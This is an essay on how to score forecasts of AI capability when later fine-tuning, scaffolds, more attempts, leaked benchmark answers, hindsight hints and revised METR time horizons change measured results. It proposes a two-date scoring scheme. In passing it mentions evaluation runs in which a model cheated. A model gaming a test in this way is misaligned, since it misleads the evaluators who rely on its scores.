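Whether later results count matters most when a question allows only one attempt. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, one standard form of RLVR raised the single-attempt score of the model that Chen and colleagues studied from 64.5% to 77.5%. With 256 attempts, the score fell from 96.2% to 93.0%. A forecast that the model would reach at least 70% on one attempt is therefore correct only if results from after the training count, while a forecast that it would reach at least 90% with 256 attempts is correct either way.

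### Hosted models that change under the same name

Outsiders can't inspect the weights of a model that runs only on a company's servers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists what may change while the model's name stays the same: the weights, the way the system splits text into tokens, the default instructions, and the software that runs the model. So a later score may come from a different model even if no outsider did any further training.

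Dated snapshots are supposed to prevent this, but users mostly have to trust the provider. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) developed a cheap way to check in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They sent a one-letter prompt to 189 hosted models from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly between requests, but a lasting shift means something has changed. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

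Six of the providers hosted 147 of these models, and the check flagged 36 changes among them, a little more than one per model per year of tracking. The check can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, and many of the changes may not have affected benchmark scores. It also works only where the provider reveals the probabilities, which providers did for 23% of the models that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers.

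Later updates should count if a forecast names a product, such as ChatGPT, because customers get them, but not if it names a model. When no reliable snapshot of the model exists, a tester can check for an update by repeating the release-day method, as Glazunov and Brand did with GPT-4 Turbo.

### More attempts and larger budgets

The base model that Chen and colleagues studied solved 28.5% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, with one attempt at each. It solved 61.4% with 16 attempts and 78.5% with 256. The weights were the same in all three cases, so a forecast that the model would solve at least half of the problems is wrong if the model gets one attempt and right if it gets 16 or 256.

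The case for counting many attempts is that a capability is what a model can do under some way of using it. Yue and colleagues chose pass@k because they wanted to find the limits of a model's reasoning, and they said explicitly that they were not measuring practical usefulness. Making many attempts is useful in practice when checking the answers takes little effort, as when a computer can verify a proof.

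Elsewhere, a person or another model has to pick the correct answer out of the wrong ones. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem, 20 attempts will include at least one correct answer 88% of the time. If a second model then picks a correct answer in half of those cases, the user gets a correct answer 44% of the time. Taking the most common answer could do worse, because the model may give one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. A score from parallel attempts with selection therefore measures the selector as well as the model, while pass@k is the score the model would get with a perfect selector.

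AI Digest's survey for 2025 had detailed rules on this. The prediction-market page *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* reproduces them for that benchmark. Any AI system counted if it worked under realistic conditions of use and had no unfair advantage over the people in the human comparison group. Tools, scaffolds and other techniques that leave the weights alone were allowed under two conditions:

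- The system could not have help that the humans lacked, such as internet access or automatic grading of several answers.
- It could not use more computation than the wages of a person doing the same task equally well would buy.

The rules listed pass@k as an example of an unfair advantage on SWE-bench Verified because programmers don't have the hidden tests, so Binksmith and colleagues excluded o3's reported 71.7%.

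They did accept the best of 128 attempts on RE-Bench, the set of machine learning problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 128 half-hour attempts cost an estimated $1,300, compared with $1,500 for a human expert working eight hours. The human results that the survey showed for comparison included a best-of-eight score, so choosing the best attempt didn't favor only the AI.

The principle is sound for questions about whether AI can replace human work, but the rules left some results hard to classify. Anthropic's parallel method, which reached 80.2% with Claude Sonnet 4, chose among several solutions without using the hidden tests. That seems to satisfy the ban on automatic grading, and the method would be eligible if it cost less than a programmer. But Binksmith and colleagues also said they accepted only the "best of 1 attempt", which, read strictly, could exclude it. It would have been clearer to limit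 the number of submissions and specify separately whether a system may write several drafts.

The limit on cost was also hard to apply. OpenAI hadn't disclosed enough about the cost of o3's FrontierMath result, so the organizers listed 24% as their best guess at o3's score within the limit. A limit based on wages also becomes looser as computation gets cheaper. If a task would cost $50 in wages and an attempt costs $10, the system can make five attempts. When the price of an attempt falls to $1, it can make 50, and the same model may pass the threshold without any new method. A limit on tokens avoids this problem, but it is a weaker test of whether the model is worth using.

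### Leaked answers and lucky runs

A model may have seen the answers to a benchmark during training. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create, partly for this reason. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the task description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the notes for a later version of the software.

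OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. The questioning doesn't show how many points each model gained from memorization, but OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks that were in their training data.

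Some of the tests were also faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Many of the tests required a detail that the task description didn't include, such as a particular function name. At least 16% of the benchmark was therefore faulty, well above Epoch AI's estimate of 5% to 10%.

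The later scores above 90% would suggest inside knowledge if no model could pass those 82 tasks without it, because the highest legitimate score would then be about 84%. But OpenAI called the flawed tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so a strong model may guess what some of the tests require, and testers may have repaired others since.

Most forecasters who predict a SWE-bench score mean it as a sign of how the model would handle problems that nobody has solved yet, which remembered answers don't show. Counting remembered answers is reasonable when the question is how useful a model is on old public code, because knowing a lot of published code is part of being good at programming.

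For a model whose weights haven't changed, memorized answers explain a later gain only if the new method draws them out better than the old one did. Fine-tuning after release and tools that let the model look up answers are more suspect, because both can supply answers that the original model had never seen.

On SWE-bench Verified, an agent may not even need the internet to find the answer, because each software project's history includes the fix that a human later made. Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the original issue and gives the model no network access. A resolver should be wary of a later score from a test without these precautions, especially if the earlier test had them.

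The AI Digest rules required contaminated scores to be adjusted or disqualified but gave no method for adjusting them. Counting every suspect task as a failure is simple, but it would underrate models that could have solved those tasks without having seen the answers. A better check is to run the same setup on tasks that were kept private or written after the model was trained. OpenAI moved to SWE-bench Pro, where its questioning of models found fewer and milder signs of memorization, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

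A scaffold can also score higher because its developers know the test. Epoch AI's prompt instructs the model not to change the project's tests, since a sensible reorganization of the code might then fail the grading. This instruction helps on any task with hidden tests, so a gain from it should count. But if a developer spends weeks adjusting a scaffold to the 500 public tasks, part of the gain may disappear on other tasks.

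Even without such tuning, reporting the best of many noisy scores biases the result upward, which can decide a yes-or-no question. Suppose the question's threshold is 70% and a developer tries 20 scaffolds that all have a true score of 69%, with chance variation of about 1 point from run to run. A single run has a 16% chance of reaching 70%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 97%. The resolver will almost certainly record a success, even though no scaffold's true score reaches the threshold.

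Running the winning scaffold again would remove the luck, but only new tasks can show whether the scaffold fits the public tasks too closely. A resolver who can't get a rerun or results on new tasks should at least ask how many setups the developer tried.

### Success with hindsight

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its ability to hack. Part of the dispute that followed was about older and smaller models. Some of them could find a flaw once someone showed them where Mythos Preview had found it. If those successes count, forecasters who said the older models could find such flaws were right, and Mythos Preview was less of an advance than it seemed.

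Such a success is evidence because it shows that the weaker model can recognize the flaw, which it must be able to do before it can find the flaw alone. The hint may also be less artificial than it looks, because a scaffold could split a large program into small pieces and show the model each one in turn.

But showing a model only the flawed code hides its false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which has a serious flaw. A model that recognizes the flaw 90% of the time looks excellent when a tester shows it only that function. If it also flags 5% of sound functions, a search of the whole program will produce about 500 false alarms. An expert who spent half an hour on each would need 250 hours to check them. If a tool could confirm the real flaw automatically, the search might be practical, and a success achieved that way should count.

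Qu's work offers a way to measure how much a hint helps. A tester gives the model the first t steps of a correct solution and records H(t), how often it completes the rest. H(0) is its success rate with no help, so the hint's contribution is H(t) − H(0). A hindsight test measures only H(t), while a prediction that a model will find new flaws is about H(0). These two rates can be far apart, as Qu found when models that had mastered each operation could not solve any chained problems.

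Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage at finding them was unclear. A forecast that an older model could "do what Mythos did" could therefore be nearly right about finding flaws and clearly wrong about exploiting them.

A fair test of the older model would give it the same program, with no hint about where to look, and count the false alarms and the cost. The person who writes the prompt should not know where the flaw is, or should finalize the prompt before anyone chooses the program. The test can still use general lessons learned from the stronger model. If people learn from its success that agents do better when they check one file at a time, that is an ordinary improvement in elicitation, and it also helps find flaws that nobody knows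 about.

### Terms to write into a prediction

Epoch AI's description of its SWE-bench Verified test is a good starting point for a forecaster. It lists the tools, the excluded tasks, the token limits and the rules on network access, and logs each change to the setup. A prediction also needs terms covering what other people might later do to the model. The table fills in these terms for an invented example: "Model X, an open-weight model, will solve at least 60% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro."

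| Term | What the example says |
|---|---|
| Model | The weights published on launch day. Later versions don't count, even under the same name. |
| Further training | Fine-tuning on up to 1,000 examples, none of them from the benchmark's software projects or written by another model. |
| Tasks and grading | The public tasks as they stood at launch. Corrections count if the benchmark's maintainers apply them to every model. |
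| Tools | A command line and a file editor, with no network access and no project history after the date of the issue. |
| Scaffold | Any published scaffold that contains nothing written for particular tasks. |
| Attempts | One submission per task. The model may write several drafts and choose among them without the hidden tests. |
| Budget | 20 million tokens per task, including all drafts and any second model that chooses among them. |
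| Human help | None during a task, and no hints based on the known solution. |
| Leaked answers | A task counts as a failure if the logs show that the model copied or recalled its published fix. |
| Repeated runs | The average of three new runs, made after the tester has settled on the setup. |
| Evidence | Public logs, which a named resolver checks. |
| Deadline | A stated date by which someone must publish the result. |

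The right entries in the table depend on the purpose of the prediction. Someone forecasting the developer's launch score could replace most of the table with "as reported by the developer on launch day". For a safety claim about the same weights, the table should allow far more training and computation, and should drop the ban on examples written by another model.

Under the terms in the table, a score of 64% from five submissions per task, graded by the hidden tests, would not settle the question. But a score of 61% from five drafts would settle it if the model itself chose which draft to submit, used no more than 20 million tokens and averaged at least 60% over the three new runs.

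## When should a prediction be scored?

The terms for Model X include a deadline but don't specify how long after release it should fall. An early deadline comes before most people have learned to use the model, but a late one keeps forecasters waiting, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by then.

### Five possible dates

Scoring a prediction at release gives fast feedback. A forecaster who learns within weeks that they were wrong can change their method before the next model comes out. The model is also still available then, and many people want to test it. The main drawback is that the result may not last, since a new scaffold months later can reverse which of two forecasters has the better Brier score. "At release" is also imprecise, because measurement takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, and it didn't add OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a December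 2025 model, to its page until February 4, 2026.

Scoring predictions at a fixed delay after release, such as twelve months, makes forecasts about different models comparable, because people have had the same amount of time to find better methods for each model. There is little evidence on how long finding those methods takes. Claude Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score was corrected in about a week, thanks to a tip from outside, and GPT-4 Turbo's score on CyberSecEval 2 jumped after two months, but the prompt "Let's think step by step" came about two years after GPT-3. The main drawback of a fixed delay is slow feedback. With a twelve-month delay, someone who forecasts a model's score a year before its release would wait two years for the result, and might repeat the same mistake many times while waiting.

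Another option is to score a prediction when the developer releases a successor. Most users then move to the new model, so the score reflects the abilities people found in the old one while it was in wide use. But the developer controls the date. Opus 4.5 had a successor after two and a half months, while other models go much longer without one. If people discover 10% of a model's remaining hidden abilities each month, they will have found 23% of them after two and a half months and 72% after twelve. Forecasters who expect little of new models would therefore score better on models that developers replace quickly.

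A resolver could instead update the scores whenever new evidence arrives. The scores would then reflect everything known at the time, but a forecaster's record would never be final, and anyone quoting it could choose a date when it looked good. For example, when Epoch AI revised its OSWorld outcome after the first results were out, a wrong forecast became right.

The last option is to treat every score as a lower bound and never record a final "no". This fits capability claims best, because a model's failure at a task so far doesn't prove that it can't do it. But sceptics could never be scored as right, and someone who predicted that every model could do everything would never be scored as wrong, so nobody could build a meaningful track record.

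### Economic forecasts and revised data

Economists have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate of a quarter's growth about a month after the quarter ends. It revises the figure in each of the next two months, again in annual updates, and sometimes years later when it changes its definitions.

The choice of figure can decide who forecast best. The bureau first estimated that the US economy shrank at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008, but by 2011 it had revised the estimate to 8.9%. A forecaster who had predicted a fall of 4% would beat one who had predicted 8% if scored against the first estimate (squared errors of 0.04 and 17.64), but would lose if scored against the 2011 estimate (24.01 and 0.81).

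To study such effects, researchers need the old figures as well as the new ones. Dean Croushore and Tom Stark, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, collected them in *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, published in 2001. Its snapshots, called vintages, show the data as a forecaster would have seen them in each quarter since 1965. They later found that a forecasting method can look deceptively accurate when researchers test it on revised data that nobody had at the time.

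There are good arguments for both figures. Forecasters can reasonably object to a late figure if it reflects a new definition of output that they couldn't have known about. But later figures use fuller records and are usually closer to the truth. Hoga and Dimitriadis found that they can also make it easier to tell good forecasts from bad ones. The Philadelphia Fed uses both, comparing the forecasts in its Survey of Professional Forecasters with the first release, the figures published one, five and nine quarters later, and the latest figure.

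AI forecasters could copy this practice, but three differences limit the comparison:

- Growth revisions go both ways, so the errors from scoring early can cancel out over many forecasts. Better elicitation mostly pushes scores up, so its errors don't.
- The bureau revises its figures on a schedule, whether or not anyone is interested in a particular quarter. Nobody has to re-test an old AI model.
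- Statisticians can still collect late tax records for a past quarter. Once a developer withdraws a model, testers can re-grade the answers they saved, but they can't try a new scaffold on it.

### Revisions to METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons show that AI measurements can rise or fall after publication. In January 2026, METR replaced its original estimates with Time Horizon 1.1. It expanded its task set from 170 to 228, repaired or removed faulty tasks, and moved to new testing software. The number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

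METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some had been well behind the best models when they were released, and the oldest, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed large changes to the scaffold. METR could include o1-preview and one early version of GPT-4 only because it had run them on the new tasks before OpenAI retired them.

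The table shows six of the re-estimated 50% time horizons, in minutes.

| Model | Original estimate | January 2026 estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

A prediction that GPT-5 would have a horizon of at least three hours went from wrong to right. The reverse happened to a prediction that the November 2023 version of GPT-4 would reach five minutes.

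METR attributes most of these changes to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs. They are therefore mainly corrections to the measurements, and unlike gains from better elicitation, they can lower a model's measured horizon as well as raise it. METR's switch to new testing software also played a small part. On the original tasks, GPT-4o and o3 succeeded significantly more often with the old software than with the new. But on the full new task set, each of the three models that METR tested with both, including GPT-4o and o3, had almost the same horizon with either.

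The revisions also made progress look faster, because they lowered the older models' horizons and raised the newer ones'. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. In a year, a five-hour horizon would grow to 23 hours at the old rate and 34 hours at the new one. Anyone who now tests a forecasting method on the revised figures is using numbers that forecasters didn't have in 2025, which is the mistake Croushore and Stark warned about.

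In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its analysis. To calculate a horizon, it fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting program had penalized steep curves more than METR intended. METR says that removing most of this penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary account of METR's data, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 went from about 14.5 hours to 12.0. For Opus 4.5, whose horizon had risen from 4.8 hours to 5.3 in January, the current figure is about 4.9.

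METR also found that a model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve flatter, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. A scaffold that only prevented careless mistakes could therefore turn a correct prediction of "at least 10 hours" into a wrong one. The earlier rule that the best known score never falls applies to the success rate on a fixed set of tasks, but not to a time horizon fitted to the same results.

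Other defensible choices also change the figures. Leaving out METR's public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon to about 7 hours, mostly because the model did very well on a few public machine learning tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting people's failed attempts at the tasks would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Plausible systematic errors in METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so it is less sensitive to changes in the analysis than it was to METR's change of tasks.

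Equal percentage gains aren't always equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyzed 26 models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

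A forecaster who wants to use time horizons should name the set of tasks and the version of the analysis. Thresholds close to an existing model's result are a poor choice, since METR (2026) says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. For most questions about one model, the success rate on a fixed list of tasks would be safer than a time horizon. METR publishes the data behind both versions, so other people can apply a corrected analysis to old and new models.

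### Ajeya Cotra's 2026 forecast

On January 14, 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model on METR's list at the time, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5 hours.

METR added Opus 4.6 on February 20, with a horizon of about 12 hours in its corrected analysis. On March 5, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. One more doubling would take the record to 24 hours, and ten months of the year remained. If the horizon doubled every 131 days, it would reach about 60 hours by the end of December. She guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours if anyone could measure it.

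She relied on more than the 12-hour estimate, whose 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Other AI agents had built a web browser and a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

On the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, the record has not reached her January median. According to Metavert, the longest horizon in METR's data file as of October 6 was about 17.4 hours, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55.1 hours. Her January median is 1.4 times that figure, and her March guess is almost 6 times it. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is either below her January median or far above it, depending on how METR treats the runs with cheating, so it doesn't settle whether a model has reached that median.

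The record is weak evidence of which of Cotra's forecasts was closer to the models' real ability. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, and only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long. The October file also had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Her March reasoning may therefore be right even though her January forecast is closer to the recorded figures.

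METR has since changed the test again. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, says that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful.

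Cotra's forecast runs until December 31, so it can't be scored yet as of early December. When the year ends, a resolver will have to choose between the tasks that METR used when she made the forecast, which can't reliably measure a 24-hour horizon, and a newer set that she hadn't seen. The newer set is better for finding out what models can do, but it is fair for scoring her forecast only if its long tasks resemble the software tasks she had in mind, and the open-ended ones probably don't.

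### Scoring outcomes that are only partly known

Statisticians call an outcome *censored* when they know only that it lies beyond some point. A horizon of "at least 16 hours" is censored because the test can't measure further. The date of a model's first success is also censored if the developer withdraws the model before it succeeds.

A forecaster can still get a fair score if the resolver uses only what is known about when the first success happened. The forecaster gives a probability that the first success will fall in each period, rather than a single probability of success. The resolver then adds up the probabilities of all outcomes consistent with the evidence to get a total, p, and records a penalty of −ln p. This penalty is the *logarithmic score*, and lower is better.

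The two invented forecasters from the earlier example gave chances of 15% and 70% that a new model would reach a threshold. Suppose they now split each chance by date.

| First success | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| At release | 5% | 40% |
| In the next nine months | 10% | 30% |
| Later or never | 85% | 30% |

The model fails at release. Their penalties depend on what happens next.

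| What happens after release | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Someone succeeds within nine months | −ln 0.10 = 2.30 | −ln 0.30 = 1.20 |
| Testers keep trying for nine months and fail | −ln 0.85 = 0.16 | −ln 0.30 = 1.20 |
| The developer withdraws the model at once | −ln 0.95 = 0.05 | −ln 0.60 = 0.51 |

In the last case, the resolver knows only that the model didn't succeed at release. A gave that outcome a 95% chance and B gave it 60%, so A is ahead by 0.46. If the resolver had counted the missing nine months as failures, A's lead would have been 1.04, and A would have received credit for tests that nobody ran.

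The method assumes that the reason for the withdrawal is unrelated to the outcome, apart from what the forecasters could already take into account. If a developer withdraws a model after privately finding that it can do something dangerous, the missing result was probably a success. Dropping such models from the record, or censoring them as if nothing were known, would favor the sceptic.

Censored scores also lose information. Suppose METR's result for Mythos Preview counts as "at least 16 hours" for Cotra's question. If her probabilities vary smoothly between the percentiles she gave, her January forecast gave this result a roughly 77% chance, for a penalty of 0.26. A forecaster whose median was 100 hours might have given it 98%, for a penalty of 0.02. The second forecaster scores slightly better, even though the result doesn't show whether the true horizon was closer to 24 hours or 100.

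### Forecasting the later gain separately

A forecaster can also predict the release score and the later gain as two separate numbers. Suppose they expect a model to score 66% at release and gain 3 points over the following year, for a total of 69%. The model instead scores 55% at release and gains 15 points, reaching 70%. The predicted total is off by only 1 point, but the forecaster overestimated the release score by 11 points and underestimated the gain by 12.

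For yes-or-no questions, let r be the chance that the model passes at release, and g the chance that it passes later if it fails at release. The total chance of success is then

r + (1 − r)g.

Forecaster B's figures are r = 40% and g = 50%, which give 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 70%. When the model fails at release and succeeds later, B's penalty of 1.20 is the sum of −ln 0.60 = 0.51 for the release and −ln 0.50 = 0.69 for the gain. A's penalty of 2.30 splits into 0.05 and 2.25. A therefore predicted the release score better, and B predicted the later gain much better. The logarithmic score always splits exactly like this, but the Brier score doesn't.

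Few people have tried to forecast these gains. Lifland, Becker and Campos did so in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, as part of risk assessment work for SaferAI. They wanted to know how much more capable a model would become after its developer published its weights or somebody stole them.

They started with the gains that Davidson and colleagues had expressed as equivalent increases in training computation, and added some of their own. They reduced many of these figures because a technique may help with only a few kinds of task. For example, they judged that teaching a model to use a web browser was equivalent to a 20-fold increase in training computation on factual questions, but only 8-fold on an average task.

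By October 2023, their running totals were 169 for better training data, 161 for choosing among several solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. Multiplying these would give more than 860 million, which is far too high because the techniques overlap. Lifland and colleagues instead ranked the totals from largest to smallest and gave each less weight than the one before:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.1296.

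This gives about 45,000. When they repeated the calculation for earlier dates, the total gain grew roughly tenfold a year.

The result depends heavily on the number 0.6, which they chose by judgment and a few spot checks. With 0.3, the gain grows about fourfold a year, and with 0.8 about 40-fold. They also fitted a curve relating training computation to scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. On that curve, a model that scores 50% would, after a year, score 67% at the fourfold rate, 76% at the tenfold rate and 87% at the 40-fold rate. A forecaster predicting whether the model will pass 70% would therefore answer no at the fourfold rate and yes at the 40-fold rate.

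Lifland and colleagues warn against taking the tenfold figure too seriously. They say the data are insufficient and recommend experiments that apply many techniques to the same model as the next step. Their trend combines results from different models, and the techniques became more expensive to run over time. Developers also now apply several of the techniques before release, so the release score already includes their effects. Gains for any single model should eventually slow. Lifland and colleagues point out that it would be practically impossible to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming without training a new model.

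They recommend that future work look mainly at raw performance. The simplest approach for a forecaster would be to collect data on how many percentage points earlier models had gained on the same benchmark twelve months after release. Very few such figures exist so far, because hardly anyone re-tests models on a schedule. Early forecasts of the gain will probably be poor, but scoring them separately keeps them from obscuring how well people predict release scores.

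### A scheme with two dates

Scoring at release and scoring after a fixed delay have largely different drawbacks, so it makes sense to use both dates. Before release, each forecaster would give one probability that the model will pass the threshold at release and another that it will have passed by the later date.

| | First date | Second date |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 30 days after release | 12 months after release, even if a successor has appeared |
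| Method | A scaffold named in the question | The best method that the terms allow, including new ones |
| Tasks, tools, attempts and token budget | Fixed when the question opens | The same |
| Who tests | The organizer | The organizer and anyone else, with the organizer re-running the best entry |
| If the model is unavailable | The question is void | The forecast gets a censored score |

Thirty days leaves time for a test like METR's, with some allowance for broken runs. The choice of twelve months is a judgment rather than a measured optimum. If a developer announces that it will retire a model early, the organizer should run the final test before the retirement date, as METR did with o1-preview.

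On the second date, the organizer should also repeat the original method. Suppose a model scored 62% at release. A year later, after the benchmark's maintainers have repaired some tasks, the original method gives 65% and the best new method gives 74%. If the model hasn't changed and random variation is small, 3 points of the rise come from the repairs and 9 from better elicitation. The organizer should change the release score to 65%, because the repairs correct the measurement on both dates. With a threshold of 70%, the answer is "no" for the first date and "yes" for the second, and neither answer changes after that.

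Forecasters would get their first scores within weeks. A sceptic who is right about the release but wrong about the gain would get credit for the release prediction and lose credit for the gain prediction. After the second date, a "no" is final, so sceptics can win questions too.

The organizer's effort could still decide the outcome. If the organizer spends only two days looking for a better method, the gains will look small and forecasters who predicted small gains will score better. Offering a prize to anyone who beats the release score would help. The prize would have to be the same for every model, or popular ones would again get more attention. The organizer should also check the winning scaffold on private tasks.

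Forecasters would still try to predict the testers' behavior as well as the model's, but naming the first scaffold and the token budget in advance leaves them less to guess. For the second date, they have to predict what people will discover when offered a known prize, which is closer to what most readers want to know about the model.

The cost of running the models seems manageable. METR makes about 1,000 runs to measure a time horizon. At about $10 per run, the average in AISI's hacking tests, a similar test would cost around $10,000. Re-testing 20 models a year with two methods each would cost about $400,000, plus the prizes and staff time. Companies already have a reason to pay for some of this work, since a policy such as Anthropic's requires the company to report regularly on the risks of its public models.

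A more serious problem with fixed terms is that a token budget that seems generous when the question opens may look small two years later. The largest recent gains came from bigger budgets, so the second score would then understate what ordinary users can do. Starting with a high budget, such as 50 million tokens per task, would delay the problem but not prevent it. The organizer could publish an extra result using the budgets that are normal by then, but shouldn't use it to score the original forecasts, since some forecasters may have said "no" because of the limit.

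A test can also become too easy during the year. If the threshold is near the top of what the test can measure, testing on the second date may give only another lower bound, like "at least 16 hours". A question that asks whether a model will reach 60% or 70% on a fixed list of tasks avoids this problem, because it can still be answered even if later models solve every task. The problem remains for questions about the exact size of the gain, since a model that scores 95% at release can gain at most 5 points.

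Finally, someone may find a method in month 13 that takes the model past the threshold. The recorded "no" should stand, because the forecast was about what people would achieve within twelve months, but nobody should cite that result as proof that the model lacks the ability.
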